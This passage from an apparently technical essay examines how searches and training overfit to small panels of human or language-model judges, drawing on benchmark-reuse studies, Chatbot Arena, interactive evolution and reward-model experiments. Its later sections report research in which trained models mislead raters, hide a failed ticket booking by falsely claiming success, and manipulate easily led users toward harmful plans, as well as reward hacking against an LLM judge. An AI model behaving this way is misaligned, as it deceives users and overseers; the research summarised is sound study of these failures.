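Using all the scores nearly triples the real gain and inflates the panel's score in the same proportion. A team that discarded this information to avoid overfitting would also lose most of the improvement. The calculation ignores noise and assumes that the effects of features add up, so it probably overstates how much a real search could learn from one batch.

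The counting argument also applies to judges. Suppose the language model sees only which car won each round. With sixteen cars per round, the first round has 16 possible winners, each of those leads to 16 more in the second, and after seven rounds there are 16^7, or about 268 million. The team trains only 112 cars, but the final winner is selected from all 268 million possibilities. For 95% confidence that its score is accurate to within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 4,600 randomly drawn judges, compared with about 1,700 for 112 cars fixed in advance. Adaptivity raises the number of judges by less than a factor of three here because the winner's identity carries only four bits per round. If the language model also saw every car's score, the number of possible searches would be far larger. The argument assumes that the model's random choices don't depend on who is on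 the panel.

### Too few judges for a guarantee

No team has thousands of judges. With ten judges, scores from 0 to 1 and a single car chosen in advance, the formula gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40/20), or about ±0.43. A car that scores 0.5 could have a true score anywhere from 0.07 to 0.93. With three judges, the margin grows to ±0.78. With ten judges and 112 cars fixed in advance, it is ±0.65, and for the adaptive search that sees only winners it is ±1.07, which is more than the full length of the scale.

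These margins are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for judges who give only zeros and ones. If the ten judges' scores for a car have a standard deviation of 0.15, the usual 95% interval for their average is about ±0.11. This interval is usable for one car that the team picked beforehand, provided the scores are roughly normal, but it does not cover a car that the search has adapted to the same ten judges.

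Methods designed for adaptive use don't help at this size either. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder's guarantee requires about a million data points for an error of 0.01. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) compares the proven guarantees for noisy answers with the simplest alternative, splitting the data and using a new piece for each round. The guarantees for noisy answers were better only when both the data set and the number of rounds were large. With ten judges and seven rounds, splitting the data would leave one or two judges per round.

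The theorems describe how the limit grows with *n*, up to unspecified constants, so the n² limit doesn't mean that ten judges can safely score a hundred cars.

Sample size is only part of the difficulty, because the formulas also assume that the data points are independent random draws from the population. Teams usually choose whichever judges are available, such as colleagues or language models they already pay for, and adding more of the same kind doesn't remove the errors they share. If the errors of ten judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, their average score is only about as reliable as that of 2.7 independent judges.

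Unlike a label in a data set, a judge's score can change because the judge gets tired, changes their mind or, in the case of a language model, is updated. This makes a judge less reliable but also harder to exploit. In experiments with leaderboards, *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority attack. This standard deviation is about 0.05 for 4,000 labels but 0.95 for ten judges, which is nearly the full width of the scale and would also hide the differences between good and bad cars. The judges' own inconsistency adds much less noise than that. If it has a standard deviation of 0.2 for each judge, it adds only about 0.06 to the panel's average.

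Judges may be safer than the theory assumes, because the hardness results need data points that can differ in a huge number of ways. Hardt and Ullman note that the problem disappears when the sample is much larger than the number of possible kinds of data point. We would have to measure how many ways judges differ to know whether this helps. If passengers differed only in whether they get carsick and whether they are in a hurry, there would be four kinds of judge. A panel with the same proportions as the population would give every car the population's average score, however long the search went on. Three judges can't include all four kinds. Ten judges drawn at random would miss at least one kind about 22% of the time if all four were equally common, and even when they included all four, the proportions would often be wrong.

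The search may also be less dangerous than the analyst in the theorems. A language model that rewrites a reward function after reading some scores usually does so to improve the car's driving, and it doesn't choose candidates to expose the panel's mistakes. For the same reason, Rogers and colleagues expect worst-case bounds to be extremely pessimistic for ordinary sequences of questions.

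## Why have reused benchmarks shown less overfitting than theory allows?

Machine learning researchers have tested models on the same public benchmarks for years, and each new model builds on what scored well before. In the worst case allowed by theory, this reuse could have badly inflated scores. Two studies by overlapping teams at Berkeley looked for such overfitting and found little. Both used test items with known answers, and whether their findings apply to a small panel of judges depends on what limited overfitting on the benchmarks.

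### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, in which a model sorts small pictures into ten classes, and ImageNet, in which it sorts photographs into a thousand. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, repeating the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. They then tested a decade's worth of models on the new images.

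Accuracy on new test images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Random variation in which new images were chosen could explain only about one point of this drop. Either researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

A single model's score can't separate these two causes, but comparing many models can. Recent models build on more rounds of tuning than early ones. If that tuning had fitted them to the old test images, their lead over the early models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew.

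| Model | Accuracy on old images | Accuracy on new images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an early method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network on the old images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Across all the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.69 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. The models' ranking by accuracy barely changed.

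Harder images are therefore the likelier cause of the fall, and Recht and colleagues showed how easily a new test set can end up with them. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, all with correctly labelled images from the same source. The versions differed in how often human labellers had picked each image as an example of its class. On the version with the most frequently picked images, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set, but on the version that best matched the old set's picking rates, it was 11.8 points lower.

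This evidence has limits. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Harder images also spread out scores that had bunched near 100%, so a growing lead could hide a little overfitting. And *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated how tuning every model on the test set affects comparisons between them.

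An objective search depends more on the ranking than on the score, because its main job is to pick the better candidate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks because they carry over to other datasets much better than accuracies do. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Rankings from individual judges are less stable. In *CyclicJudge*, the winner depended on the judge.

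### Public and private scores on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public score throughout the contest, and their private score decides the winner. Since both parts come from the same data, a public score that is consistently higher than the private one suggests overfitting.

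Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, and the largest of the 34 scored by classification accuracy had 35,247. Public and private scores were generally close. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting is most likely, the gap in the four largest accuracy competitions was at most about one percentage point. A statistical test found more large gaps than chance should produce, especially near the top of the leaderboard. The test wrongly assumed that submissions were independent, but some mild overfitting probably occurred.

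Participants who tried to exploit the public leaderboard could do so. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on Higgs boson data with almost 2,000 participants. One team, which said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Most participants don't seem to do this. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from another contest under the Ladder, which updates a participant's score only after a clear improvement, the rankings hardly changed.

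A few competitions did show large gaps. One split its data in a way that made the two parts differ, and three others had a public or private part with only 90 to 209 items. A fifth had about 4,000 test items, but all were brain recordings from the same seven people.

This last case is the closest to a small panel, because its many test items came from only a few people. If results for two recordings from the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard formula for clustered data implies that the 4,000 recordings provide as much information about people in general as about 69 independent ones would. Roelofs and colleagues treat the case as an outlier, partly because scores from such a small effective sample are noisy, so the gap doesn't prove adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for competitions scored on accuracy.

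### Would the same protection work for five judges?

The simplest explanation is that the benchmarks are large. The old ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model that gets three quarters of them right has a standard error (the typical distance between measured and true accuracy) of only 0.19 percentage points. Among a hundred equally good models, the highest score would be about half a point above the models' true accuracy.

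Suppose instead that five judges score each candidate from 0 to 1, and their scores for a candidate have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of their average is then 0.067. If errors are independent between candidates, the highest-scoring of a hundred equally good candidates would look 0.17 better than it is, equivalent to 17 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

Similarity between models also limits overfitting. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A test set that happens to suit one model probably suits the others too, so each extra model is less likely to take the lead by luck. For two equally accurate models, this agreement reduces the standard error of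 the measured difference in accuracy from 0.28 to 0.17 percentage points.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet while keeping every score within one point of its true value, at 95% confidence. If the models are chosen in advance, the usual method allows about 257,000, and accounting for their similarity allows about four times as many. Models from an automated search for network designs, which adapts to earlier scores, were even more alike, agreeing on about 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

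Candidates in an objective search are often similar too, since many are small changes to a parent. This makes it easier for five judges to tell which of two siblings is better, but it doesn't reduce the scoring errors that both inherit from the parent. The factor of four gained from similarity also can't make up for having so few judges. Under the earlier formula for fixed questions, five judges have a 95% margin of ±0.61 for a single candidate chosen in advance, so they can't guarantee even one score to within 0.01.

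A third explanation is the number of possible answers. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when labels are yes-or-no, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are a thousand classes. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that, in the worst case, the number of scores an attacker needs for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

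Their best attack on ImageNet overfitted by about 3 points after 5,000 scores, and it needed a good model to narrow each image down to its two most likely classes. The majority-vote attack described earlier would overfit by about 7 points on 50,000 yes-or-no labels after the same number of scores, without needing a model.

Judges offer much less of this protection. A judge who picks the better of two videos has only two possible answers. One verdict can also help predict others, because a judge who dislikes late braking will dislike it in every video. A search therefore doesn't have to work out each verdict separately, whereas the label of one ImageNet photograph is little help in predicting the next.

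### How little a search learns from each score

The last explanation is that researchers take very little information from a benchmark. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers respond mostly to clear improvements on the best result so far, as if they saw only the scores that the Ladder algorithm would release.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this explanation with AI agents in place of human researchers. For each of eight datasets, one agent built the best model it could, guided by scores on a validation set (data held out for comparing models). A second agent condensed the winning approach into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code, tried to rebuild the model from that prompt. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. One recipe for training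 a language model, with about thirty non-default choices, still worked when the prompt was cut to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. They did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

The agents could also overfit. Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate holdout data. These gaps disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from short prompts.

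A short prompt can easily describe a judge's quirks, though not those of thousands of test items. "Brake gently" takes only a few tokens, as does an instruction to use vocabulary the judge rewards, which raised the pass rate in Wahi's prompt search. Another agent could rebuild such a candidate from a short prompt, and the same judges would score it just as highly, so this test would miss the overfitting.

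The mathematical guarantee is also useless with so few judges. With 5,000 validation items and an agent that learns only "better" or "not better", Bertran and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement in 50 attempts. Replacing the 5,000 items with five judges raises the margin to 149 points, which is more than the whole scale. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) likewise reports that a weakness in the Ladder leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

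The Ladder explanation also assumes a single ranking of submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks that report several criteria, such as scores on different tasks. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so more submissions yield useful information. With *k* submissions, a number of criteria proportional to log *k* is enough to eliminate the Ladder's advantage in the worst case.

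Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They submitted random rules for choosing which of two language models should answer each question, and used the feedback to combine the rules by majority vote. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks.

| What the leaderboard reveals | Gap between reused and held-out scores, 90th percentile | Trials with a false winner |
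|---|---|---|
| New overall records only | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Task scores of any submission that no earlier one dominates | 8.4 points | 95% |

A false winner ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. One submission dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

A panel that reports each judge's score separately gives similar feedback, with judges in place of criteria. A search can learn more about individual judges' tastes from five separate scores than from their average. However, the attack was deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

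### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The strongest evidence of inflated scores on language-model leaderboards comes from selection among private versions. This evidence includes the 27 Meta versions, the pair of identical copies, and a test in which Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model on Chatbot Arena. Both versions had looked promising in internal tests, but they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the better result would therefore rank much higher.

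Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer who tests many versions and publishes the best. Their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

LMArena, which runs the website, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers chose this variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that the bias fades as new visitors vote. LMArena also promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

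A rough calculation supports the operators' claim about how much luck alone can add to a score. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. The identical copies had wider confidence intervals of about ±21 points. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good versions would score a little over 20 points too high.

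A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much visitors like them. LMArena considers it good to help developers find their best version. But the software developer Simon Willison complained that an earlier reply from LMArena had skipped the main point, which is that developers have a strong incentive to game the system if they can test dozens of versions and withdraw the low scores unpublished. The public also can't see how well those developers usually do.

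Hidden scores also make the inflation harder to correct. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that an existing correction for the winner's curse requires the scores of all candidates, including the ones that lost. A team running its own objective search has these scores.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a correction for published leaderboards that is based on resampling a benchmark's tasks. The researchers ranked models on a random half of the tasks, then used the other half to check how inflated the scores were. The correction removed most of the winner's bias. Applying it to a panel of five would mean resampling five judges, who may not represent the wider population.

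Chatbot Arena shows the effect of selecting among versions but not the effect of using a small panel, because its pool of voters is very large and its new votes come largely from new people. With a fixed panel, new votes come from the same five judges.

### Leaked questions are a separate problem

Training on the test questions can also inflate a language model's score. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) reports that numerous studies have found benchmark tasks in models' training data. Even if a model memorises no answers, training on a benchmark's example problems can raise its score without improving its general reasoning. Such contamination requires access to the questions or similar ones, whereas adaptive overfitting requires only the scores, so it can happen even when the test set stays secret.

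Singh and colleagues ran an experiment that is closer to contamination. Of the Arena prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month, so a developer with access to past conversations can prepare for future ones. The researchers trained three copies of a model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a standard opponent. On MMLU, a general benchmark outside the Arena, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

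Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can learn to write better chat answers without getting better at an exam.

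## What happens when the evaluators are people?

Benchmarks resist overfitting largely because they contain thousands of items. A search with human judges lacks this protection, because people get tired long before scoring thousands of candidates. Researchers have worked under this limit since the 1980s in a field called interactive evolutionary computation. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidates, breeds new ones by mixing and randomly altering the best, and repeats. Normally a formula called the fitness function scores the candidates, but in the interactive version a person looks at or listens to them and picks or rates them.

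The biologist Richard Dawkins started the field in 1986 with a program that drew branching, insect-like figures and let the user choose which ones reproduced. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers that applied the method to graphics, music, robot control, hearing aids and many other areas.

### Tired judges and shifting standards

According to Takagi, users can normally manage 10 or 20 generations at most. Populations have to stay small too, because only so many pictures fit on a screen and people can remember only a few sounds well enough to compare them.

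The driving team would soon run into this limit. Sixteen cars make 120 pairs, so each judge would watch two hours of half-minute videos per round, or fourteen hours over seven rounds. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons per round, but Takagi warns that it reliably identifies only the winner, and a search usually needs several good parents.

Users find it less tiring to give a mark out of five or seven than out of a hundred. In simulations, the lost precision slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, more than most users would sit through. Inconsistency modelled on that of real users also had little effect on the search in simulations. This fits the earlier argument that noise mainly slows a search down, whereas a judge's lasting tastes build up in the result.

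A user's standards also shift. People rate candidates relative to the others in the same round, so the same candidate may get a different mark ten rounds later. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, see an advantage in relative marks, because on a fixed scale most candidates in the later rounds would score high and the search would have little basis for choosing among them. But relative marks don't measure progress from one round to the next. If the driving judges give the average car 5 out of 10 in every round, the team can't tell whether the cars are getting better. To find out, it has to show the judges old and new cars together.

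### A model of the judge

One remedy for fatigue is a surrogate, a model that learns from a user's ratings and predicts the ratings the user hasn't given. Takagi describes an early version that rated 200 candidates by their distance from ones the user had already judged, then showed the user only the best ten. Other surrogates eventually replace the user. In one robot experiment, a person corrected the robot by shining a light on its sensors whenever it misbehaved, and the search then continued with only a model of that person.

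A surrogate adds a new term to the breakdown of the score:

surrogate's score = target quality + shared error + judge-specific error + surrogate error

Surrogate error is the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the user's lasting opinion. The search can overfit to this error as well as to the user's quirks. If the user still sees the ten best candidates, they can reject one that only the surrogate scored highly. If the search runs for several generations on the surrogate's scores alone, the errors can build up, because each generation inherits features the surrogate overrates.

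Because the surrogate doesn't get tired, it can also take the search much further from the original car than a person would. In the invented linear model from earlier, the overstatement grows with that distance.

Surrogates have little data to learn from. Twenty rounds of twenty candidates yield at most 400 ratings, and ratings from different rounds may follow different standards. Pei and Takagi note that neural networks trained on so few ratings are inaccurate. Some design tools update their model of the user after every choice. According to *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), such tools must balance overfitting and underfitting the user's latest preferences.

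Pei and Takagi describe a search that starts with a model of the past user whose ratings were most similar to the current user's, then switches to the current user's own model once that is ready. Until then, the search partly follows the tastes of someone who isn't on the panel.

A method that works with simulated users may not work with people. Takagi reports that a display sorted by predicted ratings did well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue in tests with real users. Pei and Takagi nevertheless recommend simulated users for comparing algorithms, because real people don't give repeatable answers. Their example of a simulated user is a smooth landscape made of four overlapping hills. Such a user has no odd preferences for a search to exploit, so these tests may make surrogates look safer than they are.

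### When fitting one person is the aim

A search should fit one person if that person is the whole intended population. Takagi counts 14 papers on fitting hearing aids, where the wearer's opinion is the one that matters. This leaves no judge-specific error, because the search doesn't have to satisfy anyone else. The wearer can still be wrong, for example by choosing a setting that sounds pleasant in a quiet clinic but makes speech hard to follow in a restaurant. If the manufacturer shipped one wearer's settings to every customer, they would be overfitted to that wearer.

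Police face composites are a harder case because the target is the suspect's real face, but only the witness can judge the likeness. Any error in the witness's memory ends up in the picture, and adding evaluators who never saw the suspect would not help.

Sometimes the judges' taste is just part of the experimental setup. In *A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance*, 13 volunteers voted on five versions of a melody in each of four rounds, and only the favourite survived. The researchers were studying inheritance and used the votes as a stand-in for natural selection, so it didn't matter whether other people would have liked the final melody.

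### Crowds in place of one user

When many people take part, their tastes conflict. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that avoids the conflict by never combining opinions. A visitor evolves a picture by repeatedly choosing favourites, then publishes the result. Other visitors can copy it and evolve the copy however they like, without changing the original. By August 2010, the site had more than 7,500 pictures. The average picture had gone through about 20 generations in its final user's session, and 151 in total when counting earlier users' sessions.

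Visitors could also rate one another's pictures, which provides a rough outside check on these private searches. The correlation between a picture's number of generations and its average rating was only 0.088. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the top-rated pictures had taken more than 20 generations, but the top-rated pictures averaged 154 generations, barely more than the 151 for all published pictures. Visitors kept evolving pictures until they were satisfied, but the extra generations did little to raise other people's ratings. However, the average picture received only 1.4 ratings, so noise could be hiding a stronger relationship.

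Branching works for a gallery, but the driving team needs a single reward function. DarwinTunes is a closer parallel because a large public shaped one shared population of music. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) started with 100 short loops of computer-generated sound, which listeners on the web rated on a five-point scale. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program bred the ten most popular in pairs, and the offspring replaced all 20. New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* gives totals of 6,931 listeners, 85,533 ratings, 2,513 generations and 50,480 loops.

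That is fewer than two ratings per loop, so a loop's survival typically depended on one or two people. But the average listener gave only about 12 ratings, so the listeners rotated informally and probably no single taste could steer the search for long. The experiment can't show how much this turnover helped, because its control population bred without any selection, rather than under selection by a fixed panel. By generation 100, the loops that listeners had selected had clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the control loops.

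To measure progress, MacCallum and colleagues drew 2,000 loops at random from the whole history and had listeners rate them without knowing how old each one was, which avoids the problem of shifting standards. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the researchers think the likeliest explanation is that offspring differed too much from their parents for good musical qualities to survive. The plateau is therefore not in itself a sign of overfitting.

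The university's press release, *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), presents the test as independent validation. That may be too strong, since New Atlas describes the raters as the same public asked again, and some may have helped breed the loops they were judging. With almost 7,000 listeners, any overlap probably made little difference.

A bigger question is which population the listeners represent, since even a very large pool can share a taste that most of the world does not. Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the site might have attracted "little ravers" who were breeding the dance music they already liked. In Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), Bob MacCallum, who wrote the program, described the result as "more pleasing to western people". The loops also used a Western scale and a four-beat bar from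 the start.

### Do results tuned to some people hold for others?

The cleanest way to check for overfitting to human evaluators is to test on people who were kept out of the process. Two older studies of language models did this, though neither involved an objective search.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied people who write questions for language-understanding datasets, not people who score answers. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from others. The table compares its accuracy on this split with its accuracy on a random split of the same size, for five groups of five writers who had each contributed few examples.

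| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

Geva and colleagues tested whether models did worse on unseen writers because those writers' questions were harder. For each dataset's five most productive writers, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. The model apparently hadn't learned the writer's habits before, since so few examples should not have helped this much if the questions were inherently harder.

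Such data is less varied than the number of writers suggests. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and a model trained to identify question authors could recognise that person's work well. In MNLI, which is far larger and less dependent on a few people, moving test writers' examples into the training set had little effect.

The second study, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), tested people who score answers. It introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to give answers that people prefer. About 40 contractors ranked answers, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT against the reward model, which served as a surrogate for the contractors.

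Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent evidence, the surrogate reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved the problem.

To test for overfitting to the contractors, the researchers hired others who had supplied no training data. The new contractors also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over chance when predicting the preferences of new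 people. For comparison, the original contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

This small loss is encouraging for projects with dozens of raters, but a search with three judges could do much worse. Each reward model had learned from about 32 people, compared with three on the driving team's panel and ten per round in *REvolve*. In the linear model, even with the pessimistic D of 9, a panel of 32 would reach 88% of the attainable quality, whereas a panel of three would reach half. The new contractors also came from the same two suppliers as the originals, so the test only covered similar workers, and the customers who would use the model may have had different preferences.

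BERT and GPT-3 are both long out of date. *ActReview*, the 2026 project on peer reviews described earlier, offers more recent evidence. The researchers feared they had overfitted to their language-model judge, but human annotators reached similar results to the judge's. This supports the same cautious optimism, although it tested whether people agreed with a model, not whether one group of people could stand in for another.

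### When training exploits its raters

In the examples so far, candidates drift toward the judges' tastes. Training can also produce candidates that win approval in ways the judges would object to if they understood them.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that a language model trained on human feedback can learn to convince people that wrong answers are right, on both factual questions and programming tasks. When they repeated the training with a reward for correct answers only, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the factual questions, this reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Approval can therefore overstate or understate correctness. If people in general find the errors hard to spot, the evaluators' mistake is a shared error, and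 new raters would be fooled too.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also studied weaknesses that only some raters have. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model tried to book tickets and ran into an error that no user could see. It learned to hide the failure, sometimes by reporting that the booking had gone through. New users of the same kind would not have helped, because they could not have seen the error either.

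In another task, Williams and colleagues had simulated users talk about personal problems. Some users were easily led and others independent, and only the easily led ones rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Real users might be harder to pick out, because the language model that wrote the backgrounds was told to hint at how easily led each person was.

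The change often didn't show up on common safety tests, where the trained models scored no worse than before on toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training had limited effect. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

A fresh group of evaluators can easily miss a problem like this. If 2% of people are susceptible, a random group of ten will include none of them 82% of the time. It takes 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A panel of three would include a susceptible person only about 6% of the time, but that person's marks would then count for a third of every candidate's average score.

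A candidate needs some information about who is judging to target a judge. The driving team's cars have none, because all three judges watch the same recordings. A search over chatbot prompts is more vulnerable to this targeting if the evaluators talk to each chatbot themselves, because their messages can reveal what they want to hear.

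## What happens when a model is trained against one language-model judge?

Unlike people, a language-model judge doesn't tire, so it can grade every answer a model gives during training. A single training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) requested 76,800 scores from one judge, whereas the driving team's judges see 112 cars in total.

In this kind of training, the judge and its instructions stay fixed while training updates the weights of the model, called the policy, to raise its scores. This is not an objective search, but it is still adaptive and depends on one evaluator, so these experiments show what long optimization against a single judge can do.

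### Comparing two judges

In the standard design, one judge supplies the reward. A second judge, usually stronger and more expensive, grades the policy at intervals without influencing the training. Researchers then compare how the two scores develop. Leaving out noise, the earlier breakdown of a score gives

training judge's score = target quality + shared error + training judge's own error

reference judge's score = target quality + shared error + reference judge's own error

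"Shared" error here means error common to these two judges. Subtracting one score from the other cancels target quality and shared error, so the gap reflects only the judges' own errors. If one judge is just more lenient, the gap stays constant. If the gap widens, the policy is probably finding things that only the training judge rewards. But when both scores rise, the cause could be better answers or a growing shared error, and we can't tell which from the gap. This problem doesn't arise when the answer can be checked, as with the solution to a maths problem, but many tasks have no checkable answer.

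In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

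Yang and colleagues concede that a reference judge whose errors change with the policy could also produce this divergence. But late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the reference judge. The divergence therefore looks like the result of errors specific to GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

The design goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used reward models for both roles. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to imitate it and optimized policies against the imitations. Because the large model defines target quality, every lasting mistake by an imitation counts as judge-specific error. The setup can't show what happens when the standard differs from what people want, which Gao and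 colleagues name as its main limitation.

For reinforcement learning, the earlier curve for picking the best of *n* answers changes slightly, to

gain = d(α − β ln d)

where *d* is again the distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). That is about 37% of the distance at which the formula would wipe out the whole gain. Larger imitations had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at about the same distance, with nearly the same gap between the two scores. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect on real quality as stopping early.

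More labels for the training judge bring only the slow, square-root-of-a-logarithm improvement described earlier. In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues also prove that

real gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the square of *d*, M is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better. If *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by just over a third.

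### Inflated scores without any training

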